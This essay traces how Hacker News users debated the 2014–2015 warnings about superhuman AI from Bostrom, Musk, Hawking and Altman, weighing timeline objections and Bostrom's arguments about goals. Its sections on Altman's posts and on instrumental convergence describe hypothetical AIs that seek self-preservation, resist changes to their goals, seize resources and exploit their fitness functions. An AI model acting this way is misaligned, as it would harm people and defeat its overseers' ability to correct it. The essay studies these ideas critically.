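# How Hacker News received the AI risk warnings of Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Altman, 2014–2015

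## The warnings and the forum that debated them

Between May 2014 and February 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman each warned publicly that machines more intelligent than people could end humanity. Users of Hacker News (HN), a link-sharing and discussion forum for programmers and startup founders, argued over these warnings as they appeared. Many of them wrote software for a living, and Altman was president of the company that runs the forum.

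The warnings share a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Nobody had built one in 2014, when each working system handled one kind of task, such as recognising images. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Altman wrote of "superhuman machine intelligence" (SMI) instead, because he thought the word "artificial" sounded unreal or second-rate. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway process that could lead from AGI to superintelligence. An AI would improve itself, the improved version would be better at making improvements, and each round would speed up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. It matters to the warnings because an explosion might not leave people time to notice and correct mistakes, whereas a slower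 approach to superintelligence would. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

### How Hacker News worked

Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investment firm, runs HN. The firm invests a small amount of money in a large number of startups twice a year, according to its *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), and HN's pages have a link at the bottom for founders who want to apply. Altman was Y Combinator's president when he wrote his two posts on machine intelligence, and VentureBeat identified him as such in its report on the second.

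Anyone with an account can submit a link, usually to a news story or a blog post, or ask other users a question. Users vote for the submissions they like, and each vote adds a point. The ranking formula divides a submission's points by a power of its age, so a story reaches the front page only if votes arrive quickly, and most stories drop off within a day or so. User flags and moderators can push a story down sooner.

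Each submission has a thread where readers can comment on the story or reply to other comments. Replies are indented under the comment they answer, so one thread often holds several separate arguments. Users vote on comments too, and the votes help decide which ones appear near the top, but since 2011 HN has shown a comment's score only to the person who wrote it. Everyone else typically sees a username, a date, some links and the text, as in a comment by bokonist (2015) from a thread titled "The Mind of Marc Andreessen". Most usernames are pseudonyms, and readers have to take claims of expertise on trust.

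These rules limit what anyone can infer from an old thread. A submission's points and comment count measure how much attention the story drew, and a popular link can easily have a hostile thread. Even a forceful comment may have had fifty votes or none.

### Hawking, Bostrom and Musk in 2014

Hawking published the first of the warnings in May 2014, in an article for the British newspaper The Independent written with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that creating AI would be the largest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious work on the problem. The Daily Dot later reported, in *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, that the article had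 set off arguments about whether robots would enslave people, though the four had written something quite different.

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* that summer. The publisher's summary, which appears in HN Books' *Hacker News Comments on Superintelligence*, outlines his case. Humans dominate the earth because their brains have a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machine brains came to surpass human ones, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. But humans have the advantage of making the first move, and they might be able to set the starting conditions of a "seed" AI so that they would survive the intelligence explosion that followed. Bostrom's best-known illustration of how this could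 go wrong is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that is given the task of making paperclips and uses up the world to do it.

Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought Bostrom's book to a much larger public. On 2 August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk*. Several HN users mentioned his recommendation in the following months. In comments collected by Hacker News Books, a website that tracks the books HN users name, AJ007 thanked Musk for the tip on 16 October 2014, and davidrusu linked to the tweet on 30 January 2015, remarking that the book had convinced Musk of the danger. Another user, chubot, wrote on 19 April 2015 that he had read the book essentially because Musk tweeted about it, but thought its premise was flawed. On 8 May 2015 arkx described "a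 new wave of fear of strong AI" and traced it to Bostrom's writings and Musk's help in spreading them. The warnings were therefore not all independent, since Musk was partly passing on Bostrom's argument.

On 24 October 2014 Musk took questions at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference for the centenary of its aeronautics department. Asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether he thought it was close to ready, he replied that people should be very careful, that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at both the national and the international level. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we’re summoning the demon", and referred to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is wrongly sure that he can control the demon. When a questioner brought up HAL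 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Musk answered that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" beside what he was imagining, according to The Daily Dot's transcription. Three days later Fortune published *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

Musk's answer was unprepared. He expressed a fear, suggested a policy and used a metaphor, but did not explain why control would fail. Readers who saw only the headline had little to dispute except the metaphor. His involvement in the field was more practical than his language suggests. He had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build software that thinks like a person, and had told CNBC in June that he wanted to "keep an eye" on the field. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, he had also joined its advisory board.

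Hawking returned to the subject on 2 December 2014. The BBC had asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which learned how he thought and suggested words he might want next. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he granted that such primitive forms of AI had been very useful, but he worried about AI that could match or surpass people. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said. His reason was the intelligence explosion, in which such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and "would be superseded".

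The same article carried a milder view from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within the next few decades and said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them. But he believed people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time", and he was betting on a good outcome. For a while the interview was the most-read and most-shared story on the BBC's website, according to *[LINK] Steven Hawking warns of the dangers of AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people had worried about AI for years. The post also noted that the story didn't mention existing work on making AI friendly.

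### The open letter and Musk's gift

The next statement came from AI researchers, and its language was much calmer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an organisation that works on catastrophic risks from new technologies, brought researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. On 11 January it announced an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily, that its potential benefits were huge, and that it was important to learn how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and said this work would need economics, law, philosophy and computer security, among other fields.

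A person could sign the letter without believing AI might kill everyone. The signatures still mattered, because they countered the complaint that only outsiders were worried. More than 70 researchers had signed by the first day, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Russell; Tom Dietterich, the president of the main professional association for AI; Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research; and all three founders of Google's laboratory DeepMind. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk signed as well. By the time the association's magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the letter had close to 7,000 signatures, and it later passed 11,000. Most of the later names are weaker evidence of expert opinion than the first 70, because anyone could sign.

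HN users disagreed about whether FLI seriously believed in an intelligence explosion. One user thought that even this group did not. On the day of the announcement, jimrandomh replied in a comment on Hacker News Books that, as he understood it, FLI took the possibility "pretty seriously", though it was unclear whether it would happen.

Days later, on 15 January, FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for a worldwide programme of research grants. In the announcement, as carried in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said he agreed with the "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Most of the money was for technical AI research and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015). Fortune (2015) reported that by 1 July, 37 research groups had received shares of about $7 million, and that the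 Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, was a partner in the scheme.

### Altman's "Machine intelligence, part 1"

Altman published his first post on 25 February 2015, according to The Browser's *Norman Mailer, Machine Intelligence, Good Losers, Bayes' Theorem, Bob Dylan, Robot Workers* (2015). In about a thousand words, he gave a fuller argument than Musk had at MIT or Hawking had at the BBC, and he recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

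Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) begins by calling superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen, but that they were unlikely to kill everyone and people already feared them. His ranking depends at least as much on how complete the loss would be as on its likelihood. Most people in the field felt that SMI was many years away. Altman did not dispute this, but he found it hard to believe that SMI would never come.

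He then argued that a machine could kill people without being malevolent like the robots of science fiction. He thought it more probable that the machine "simply doesn’t care about us much either way" and would kill people while pursuing some other goal. Most goals, if one thinks about them long enough, could make use of resources that humans are using, and some, such as self-preservation, might be easier to reach with no humans around. He compared this to people washing their hands because bacteria are in the way, without bearing them any ill will.

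Altman noted that most work on machine intelligence involves a "fitness function", a quantity that the program tries to make as large as possible. He thought that someone would probably, sooner or later, give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing. Even if nobody did, a program might adopt survival as a goal unprompted, because it would be a useful step towards many other goals. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had also learned that programs often satisfy their fitness function in ways their programmers did not predict. If humans then ceased to be the fittest species, evolution would in a sense be working as designed, but he felt that people should fight it, though he was not sure they could. One of his favourite explanations for the apparent absence of alien civilisations was that biological intelligence always ends up creating machines that wipe it out.

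The next step in the argument depends on speed, because people would have time to react to a machine that improved slowly. Altman claimed that human-written programs and computing power were both improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would add a second exponential. Progress could look slow and "then all of a sudden go vertical", though he allowed that it might also be so gradual that people would barely notice. The claim about speed is the weakest step in the post, because the second exponential describes software that did not yet exist, and a doubter would question whether such software would improve itself at that rate.

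The rest of the post explains why clever people might misjudge how far away machine intelligence is. He argued that they keep changing the definition: once a program masters chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they decide that the task never needed much intelligence. He compared Pong, a video game then forty years old, with current virtual reality and asked where another forty years would lead. He conceded that the same forty years had brought little progress on the parts that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity. But he suggested that creativity might emerge from a small number of algorithms running on a great deal of computing power. Human brains do not look very different from chimpanzee brains, he noted, yet their abilities are wildly different. Since nobody understood how human intelligence worked, researchers could be completely off track or "one algorithm away".

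Altman closed by attacking people who agreed that SMI would be very dangerous but assumed that it was impossible or definitely far off. He called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". The charge is fair as a criticism of certainty, because people who don't know how far off SMI is can't be confident that it is far off. But this uncertainty does little to support his own opening claim. To say "probably" there, he needed a reason to expect an indifferent machine to be strong enough to win, and the only one he gave in the post was the disputed step about speed.

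Altman's second post, a few days later, asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He then published *Technology predictions*, a list of confident predictions that had failed, including Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as moonshine. The last entry is the view that SMI is "prima facie ridiculous", which Altman attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015". Bostrom made a related complaint that year in *A Difficult Topic* (Bostrom, 2015), writing that people formed opinions on machine intelligence too quickly, tended to turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché, and for some reason felt obliged to bring up science fiction.

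### The surviving comments

Much of the easily searchable record of how HN users responded consists of comments that name Bostrom's book, and these lean heavily in its favour. Hacker News Books lists 90 comments under *Superintelligence*. Of the first fourteen listed from 2014 and 2015, twelve recommend or defend the book, one is neutral and one, by chubot, is sceptical. This is not a reliable measure of opinion on HN, because Hacker News Books uses software that searches for book recommendations, and users who thought the whole subject silly had little reason to name the book.

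HN Books, a second and smaller collection, also includes replies to some of the comments, and far more disagreement appears there. One writer calls the risk of an AI apocalypse negligible and says the movement around it neglects surveillance, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. But the dated entries are from 2016 and 2017, after the first reactions, and many of the others have no name or date.

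Comments cut off from their threads are also easy to misread. On 2 December 2014 cousin_it objected that "that guy is not an AI researcher" and that his claims were very misinformed. Hawking's BBC interview appeared the same day, but the comment defends concern about existential risk, and without the thread readers can't tell who "that guy" was. Readers also rely on pseudonymous commenters to disclose their interests, as cousin_it did in the same comment by saying that he had done mathematical work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to this risk, and might be biased towards its view. Comments like these can establish only that a particular person made a particular argument on a particular day.

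Some people who took the danger seriously may have left no comments. One LessWrong member recalled in 2025 that he had written little about AI on HN ten years earlier, because even explaining why AI was dangerous tended to make some readers keen on it. He meant people attracted to power, who would reason that anything so dangerous must be powerful. This is one man's memory after a decade, and we can't tell how many others kept quiet for the same reason.

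## The objection that superhuman AI was too far off to worry about

Critics of the warnings often saw no reason to worry because they thought superhuman AI would not exist for a very long time. A reader could hold this view and still accept everything Altman wrote about indifferent machines. Muehlhauser (2015), who had until recently run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed nine replies he had written to critics in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, and tagged six of them "timelines".

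The objection has three premises: nobody knows how to build AGI, people can't make a machine safe before they can describe it, and trying to do so takes effort away from existing problems. A critic needs all three, because someone who accepts only the first could still want researchers to start early.

### No path to AGI

On 4 March 2015, AndrewKemendo replied to an HN user who had written of "something which has a clear and rational path to becoming dangerous". In the comment, which Hacker News Books reproduces, he said there was no such path. He told the user to reread *Superintelligence*, and dismissed it and similar books as "wild speculation about paperclip maximizers and out of control drones". He added that nobody had a path, "not even AGI researchers", who were trying to build AGI. Six weeks later, chubot agreed that the supposed path wasn't credible and rated the threat orders of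 magnitude less likely than having to evacuate the entire planet.

AndrewKemendo conflated two claims. The other user had written about a path from AI to danger, and he answered partly that researchers had no path to AGI. He was right in 2015, but the lack of a path is poor evidence of distance, because a field can lack one until shortly before somebody finds it. Altman's list of failed predictions included Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, for example. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's remarks in September 1933 and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Such lists are selective, and most of the predictions on Altman's were too pessimistic. One was too optimistic, the confident view of "many otherwise smart people" in 2013 that Bitcoin would trade at $10,000 by the end of 2014.

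In a footnote to his second post, Altman sketched a way to estimate when superhuman AI would arrive. He assumed that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that an average neuron fires five times a second. That makes 500 trillion synaptic events a second. If a computer needed ten arithmetic operations to imitate each event, it would have to perform 5 quadrillion operations a second. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of 2015, could already perform about 34 quadrillion. By this estimate, the hardware existed and only the algorithms were missing. The estimate is very crude, since a real synapse may take far more than ten operations to imitate.

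Altman wrote that neural networks had surprised him by captioning photographs of complex scenes, and that other programs had beaten people at video games the programs had never seen before. He thought progress was weaker in unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data, and that this was probably critical. He estimated that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". He and many of the sceptics therefore disagreed less about when it would arrive than about what to do in the meantime.

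### Warp drives, teleporters and the brain

One HN user compared human-level AI to warp drives and teleporters. On 3 March 2015, ggreer replied that the comparison failed because "human-level natural intelligence exists", unlike warp drives. He wrote that the brain isn't magic, and that people would eventually work out its algorithms and improve them, after which nothing would stop the algorithms from improving themselves. To show that there was room for improvement, he quoted Bostrom's remark that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species" able to start a technological civilisation.

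This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AGI is impossible, since a brain plainly doesn't violate the laws of physics, as a warp drive might. It is a much weaker reply to someone who thinks AGI is remote. The sun shows that nuclear fusion is possible, but by 2015 engineers had been trying to build a fusion power plant for more than half a century. The step from human-level to superhuman intelligence also needs its own argument, and Bostrom's remark makes that step plausible but doesn't indicate how long it would take.

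On 19 April 2015 jeremynixon argued that a writer named Oates, who had apparently judged the danger by the limits of current systems, had missed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion, in jeremynixon's view, made it hard to compare those limits with the behaviour of a superhuman machine. That is true once an explosion begins, but until then the limits of current systems are some of the best evidence of how far off it is.

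Some commenters who took the danger seriously agreed that superhuman AI was probably not close. On 21 July 2015 nemo1618 wrote that the threat from a superintelligent AI was "certainly real" if somebody had one. He guessed that nobody would build one soon, though he found it hard to predict how far off it was. His worst case was a lone hacker inventing one and releasing it without warning.

### Overpopulation on Mars

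The best-known form of the objection came from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In early 2015 Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. OphilaDros (2015) posted the remark for discussion on LessWrong that March, in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). Ng had publicly argued against the fear by 27 February, when Siegel (2015), in *The case against killer robots*, linked to an article about him on the news site Fusion.

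None of the comments that Hacker News Books lists under Bostrom's book uses the phrase, so HN users should not get the credit for it. A similar comparison had appeared earlier on another technology forum, Slashdot (2015), where TiggertheMad, a self-described veteran programmer, wrote on 15 January that worrying about killer AI was like worrying about the sun burning out. He put the danger about a century away, because nobody could yet build a computer that modelled the activity of a bug's brain.

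In the fuller version of his analogy, Ng said that in hundreds of years people might have colonised Mars and might be dying there of pollution, and someone might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that working on the problem now would not be productive. Similarly, AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) quotes another version, in which he also distinguished intelligence from sentience.

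Ng gave his technical reasons in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a Quora answer that HuffPost republished. He wrote that almost all the economic and social value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Because the supply of labelled data limits this method, he saw no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity". He found unsupervised learning exciting because unlabelled data is far more plentiful, and he hoped for a breakthrough, but wrote that "none of us can predict when there will be one".

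That admission weakens his case. The comparison with Mars depends on being confident that the breakthrough is centuries away, which nobody can be if the breakthrough is unpredictable.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion denied that Ng was mocking the concern. They read him as saying only that he knew of no productive way to work on it, which they thought was accurate, in the ordinary sense of "productive", even for someone who had looked into the issue. They added that Ng had left open whether the problem deserved unproductive work, though he had chosen an analogy in which it clearly didn't. Another participant disagreed, arguing that an analogy with an absurd project implies that the project is absurd. Ng's words support both readings, but the narrower one is more useful because it makes the disagreement about research, and someone could answer Ng by naming a problem worth working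 on.

Some HN users doubted that anyone knew enough about superintelligence to study it productively. On 23 December 2016 mundo listed several criticisms from a sceptical talk that he considered fair and rather important, including that people studying superintelligence were like alchemists, who understood too little to set themselves realistic goals. But on 2 March 2015 frabcus had argued that the subject needed more attention because it was so poorly understood. He enjoyed Bostrom's book but found its analysis of what AIs might do and how to control them "such a mess". To him this showed that collective knowledge of the subject was a mess too, and so Bostrom's call for more attention was right.

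Confusion about a subject is a reason to study it only if study is likely to reduce the confusion, which the alchemists' critics would deny, so confusion alone doesn't prove frabcus right. But parts of the problem did not depend on the design of a future machine. As a student, Altman had seen programs achieve their goals in ways their programmers hadn't predicted, so researchers could study that failure in systems they already had. By July 2015, 37 groups had at least found research to propose and had received grants from Musk's gift.

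### The problems that already existed

Ng thought fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He wanted them to address unemployment instead, because machines might displace workers in many fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. He thought the people who built AI should take responsibility for helping the workers it displaced.

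Some HN users worried about jobs before they had read anything about extinction. On 13 August 2014, netcraft asked what would happen to 3.6 million truck, delivery and taxi drivers once vehicles drove themselves. He had not yet read *Superintelligence*, but people had recommended it to him and he hoped it might be relevant. The book is mostly about something else, which suggests how easily people mixed the two worries at the time. Others treated them as competing concerns. When Musk's gift became news in January 2015, ggreer complained that people in the thread were so sure of their objections that they thought "$10 million spent on AI safety is a waste".

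Altman treated job losses and the risk of extinction as parts of one problem. In his February 2015 essay "The Software Revolution", he argued that software would create wealth but destroy jobs, and that finding new jobs for billions of people would be very hard. He also argued that software would put great power in the hands of small groups. Making an atomic bomb had taken the resources of a nation, because enriching uranium takes a huge amount of energy. Developing an AI that could end human life might take only "a few hundred people in an office building" with laptops. He found it astonishing that no serious efforts were under way to combat the threats from AI and synthetic biology. A reader could accept his argument about jobs without accepting the one about extinction, but he didn't argue that governments had to choose between the two problems.

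The writer of an undated comment in HN Books defended the same position. He agreed with an article about the flaws of current AI and accepted that people would soon need to deal with the economic effects of self-driving cars. He said this did not rule out research into keeping more advanced systems under control, because the two problems had different timescales and both deserved clever people's time.

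The critics were right that limited time and money forced some trade-off, but it was small in 2015. Musk's $10 million was a small fraction of the $400 million or more that Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind a year earlier, and much of it went to technical researchers who would not otherwise have worked on retraining truck drivers. The trade-off would be a stronger objection to a programme that cost billions.

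### When waiting would be reasonable

The Mars analogy works because people would see overpopulation coming long before it happened. If 1,000 people settled on Mars and their number grew by 2 per cent a year, they would need about 350 years to reach one million. People on Earth could see the problem developing and stop sending ships. In general, waiting is reasonable if the warning period will be longer than preparation takes.

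People disagreed about how much time there was to prepare for superhuman AI. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of AI experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. One group was the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 29 of whom replied. Their median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2024, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. On 7 August 2016, the HN user chae correctly recalled the 2070 figure and pointed other readers to Bostrom's book.

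The table shows the chance that HLMI arrives before safety research ends, assuming that the research takes twenty years and that the chance rises at a constant rate between the survey's dates.

| Research begins | Research ends | Chance that HLMI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2024 | 10% |
| 2015 | 2035 | about 27% |
| 2025 | 2045 | about 42% |
| 2030 | 2050 | 50% |
| 2050 | 2070 | 90% |

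On these figures, waiting from 2015 until 2025 adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of being late. The same researchers gave an average probability of 8 per cent to an "existential catastrophe", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. If finished research would remove that danger completely, waiting ten years would add about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. That is a lot of added risk to accept to save a few million dollars a year. For someone who expects HLMI in 2215, as Ng's "hundreds of years" would imply, waiting adds no risk until 2195.

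The calculation assumes that early research is as useful as later research, which Ng would deny. Suppose instead that ten years of work before anyone knows what AGI looks like achieve only as much as one year of work afterwards. Starting in 2015 would then mean finishing in 2044 instead of 2045, and waiting would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of being late. The value of early work therefore matters about as much as the arrival date, but most of the argument on HN was about the date. The survey is also weak evidence, since few of the researchers replied, they were experts in building AI rather than in forecasting, and HLMI falls short of superintelligence.

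Muehlhauser, who wrote the World Economic Forum article in December 2014, said that he and Bostrom expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, and that their argument did not assume exponential progress. They wanted research to begin because it would probably take several decades, as managing climate change does. He conceded that they might be wrong about the difficulty, and that the world might cooperate to solve the problem when it drew nearer, as it had with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

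Muehlhauser's argument is better than Altman's charge of "sloppy, dangerous thinking", because a person can be quite uncertain about when superhuman AI will arrive and still think that early research would be wasted. Muehlhauser gives that person an estimate to dispute.

### How the timing claims have aged

Ng repeated his line about Mars at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). The same day in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In an HN Books exchange from about that time, one commenter noted that computers had mastered Go a decade or two earlier than people had predicted.

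The same commenter suggested that programmers would take automation more seriously "once it's their own jobs that are on the line". Another programmer answered that programmers would all love to write a program that replaced them, but that it wasn't happening soon. A third argued that programming would be hard to automate because it is "exceptionally ill-defined". Go has fixed rules, this commenter said, while a programmer has to turn a vague request into something specific enough for a computer. A fourth replied that working out what people want and writing the code are separate skills.

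Some sceptics grew more confident. On 28 August 2019 scottlocklin guessed that machine learning would be about as useful in five years as it was at the time, and that no company based on AI would be profitable. By August 2024 OpenAI's ChatGPT had some 200 million weekly users, many of whom used it to write text and code. His guess about profits was more accurate, since OpenAI was still losing money.

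Ng was right that labelled data limited the systems of 2015, and the breakthrough he hoped for came within a few years. Language models get most of their initial training by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no human labels. Developers also built these models without first modelling a bug's brain, which TiggertheMad's reasoning implied they would have to do.

Software engineering gives the clearest measure of progress since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that this length was about an hour for the best model and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have since completed much longer tasks.

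These are largely software tasks, and a machine that fails half of them is not a superintelligence. Even so, the forecasts of a century or more now look badly wrong, and the HN programmers who expected their own work to be safe from automation for a long time were wrong about the subject they knew best. The people who worried in 2015 deserve less credit for foresight than this suggests. Altman expected a wait of decades, nemo1618 did not expect AGI in the near future, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected it later than many AI researchers did. But they were right not to rely on a distant date, and a twenty-year research programme begun in 2015 would still have nine years to run.

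METR's figures show what models can do when someone gives them a task. They don't give the probability that a more capable machine would act against people, or that people would fail to stop it. A critic can therefore drop the claim that superhuman AI is far off and still conclude that it isn't worth worrying about. *ASI existential risk*, a later essay on artificial superintelligence, quotes Ng's remark about Mars. It also quotes him saying that he doesn't see how such a machine could lead to human extinction, an objection that doesn't depend on when the machine arrives.

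## Objections about what a machine would want and whether it could be contained

Someone who expected superhuman AI within a few decades could still ask why it would harm anyone, and why people couldn't simply keep it locked up. HN users raised both questions in 2014 and 2015. Bostrom had published answers years earlier, and the users who took the risk seriously mostly drew on his answers.

### Bostrom's argument about goals

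Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to other goals. For a woman saving up for a house, the money is an instrumental goal, and the house, or the life she expects to lead in it, is the final goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, gave the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to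 be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

His other premise, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain goals because they are useful for a wide range of final goals. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Altman made the same argument about survival in his first post. An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because after the change it would no longer work towards its current one.

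Together, these premises imply that a capable agent with a carelessly chosen goal could have reason to take resources that people need and to get rid of people who might interfere. Altman's post described this kind of indifferent machine. On 20 September 2014 ggreer quoted AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's line "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you", which continues by noting that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else.

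The argument establishes less than some of its supporters assumed. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and an agent can be possible without anyone being likely to build it. The conclusion also requires the agent to be powerful enough to get its way. Most objections on HN concerned one of these two gaps, although commenters rarely put it like that.

### Paperclips and the digits of pi

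Bostrom (2003) used the paperclip maximizer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, more than ten years before his book came out. In the example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its paperclip factories spread from the earth into a growing part of space. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom devised the example to show that people wrongly imagine such machines as very clever maths nerds.

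On 15 January 2015 enoch_r replied to an HN user who expected people to use AI for their own benefit, as they use all tools. He asked readers to imagine a superintelligent AI built for the harmless purpose of calculating pi. If its only goal were to produce as many digits as possible, he wrote, it would harvest the world's resources to add computing power, and that would "literally mean the end of humanity". He said it would value the digits infinitely more than people's pleas for mercy. Bostrom had used the same example in 2012.

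The logic is easier to follow with an AI that computes digits of pi than with one that makes paperclips. The goal is clearly not wicked, but the AI can never finish because the digits never end. More computers always produce more digits, and computers need materials and energy that people are using for other things.

Bostrom argued that limiting an AI's goal to a fixed number of items might not stop it from acquiring resources. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips might continue because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. If it were 99 per cent sure, and each check found and corrected nine-tenths of any remaining errors, one check would raise its confidence to 99.9 per cent and the next to 99.99 per cent, but it would never reach 100. If checking had no downside for the AI, it would always have a reason to check again.

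Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his condition that the AI loses nothing by checking. If each check carried a penalty of just a millionth of what success was worth to the AI, it would stop after the fourth. A small penalty therefore prevents this disaster, provided that the designers remember to include it. It might not stop an AI that calculates digits of pi, because each new digit is worth as much to the AI as the last.

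### Whether a clever machine would know what people meant

On 30 September 2014 mariusz79, who had not read the book, called the paperclip story "a really silly thing". He wrote that making paperclips takes only a simple automaton, so nobody would need a superintelligence for it. If people did use an AI, he argued, it should know how many paperclips they needed and what for. He thought an AI would have to be really dumb to destroy people in order to make paperclips for them.

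The same day, chroma wrote that people far too often anthropomorphise AI or draw on fiction, and quoted Bostrom's remark that an algorithm "just does what it does", however absurd the result looks to people. From this, chroma concluded that researchers who succeeded in building general AI would have to choose its goals very carefully.

The point about the automaton is true but doesn't affect the argument, which works equally well with a goal that does require great intelligence. The point about understanding is more serious. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a LessWrong reading group on the book, includes Bostrom's answer that the AI may well understand what its programmers meant, but its final goal is the one they gave it. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

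Programmers should have found this easy to accept, since they often see a computer do what they told it to do and not what they intended. Someone made the comparison in an undated comment in HN Books, writing that a programmer can name a function "be_nice_to_people()" but the name has no effect on what the function does.

Better instructions may not be enough. In August 2014 the philosopher John Danaher worked through some of Bostrom's examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom (2014) observes in *Superintelligence* that a programmer would have similar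 trouble with justice, freedom or democracy.

These examples assume that programmers write the goal down and the AI then pursues it literally. A better version of mariusz79's objection would be that programmers should make "do what we mean" the goal. Bostrom suggested something similar in 2003, which was to ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request. It's a good idea, and it looks more practical now than it did in 2014 because current language models can interpret vague requests. But it works only if the AI already aims to honour people's intentions, and giving it that aim is the original problem.

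### Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

On 15 January 2015, ggreer complained about the thread on Musk's gift and listed several of the objections people had raised, including "Any AI smarter than us will be more moral than us." He didn't answer that one, but wrote that some very smart people had thought hard about such objections and were still worried, and that Bostrom's book "puts the comments here to shame".

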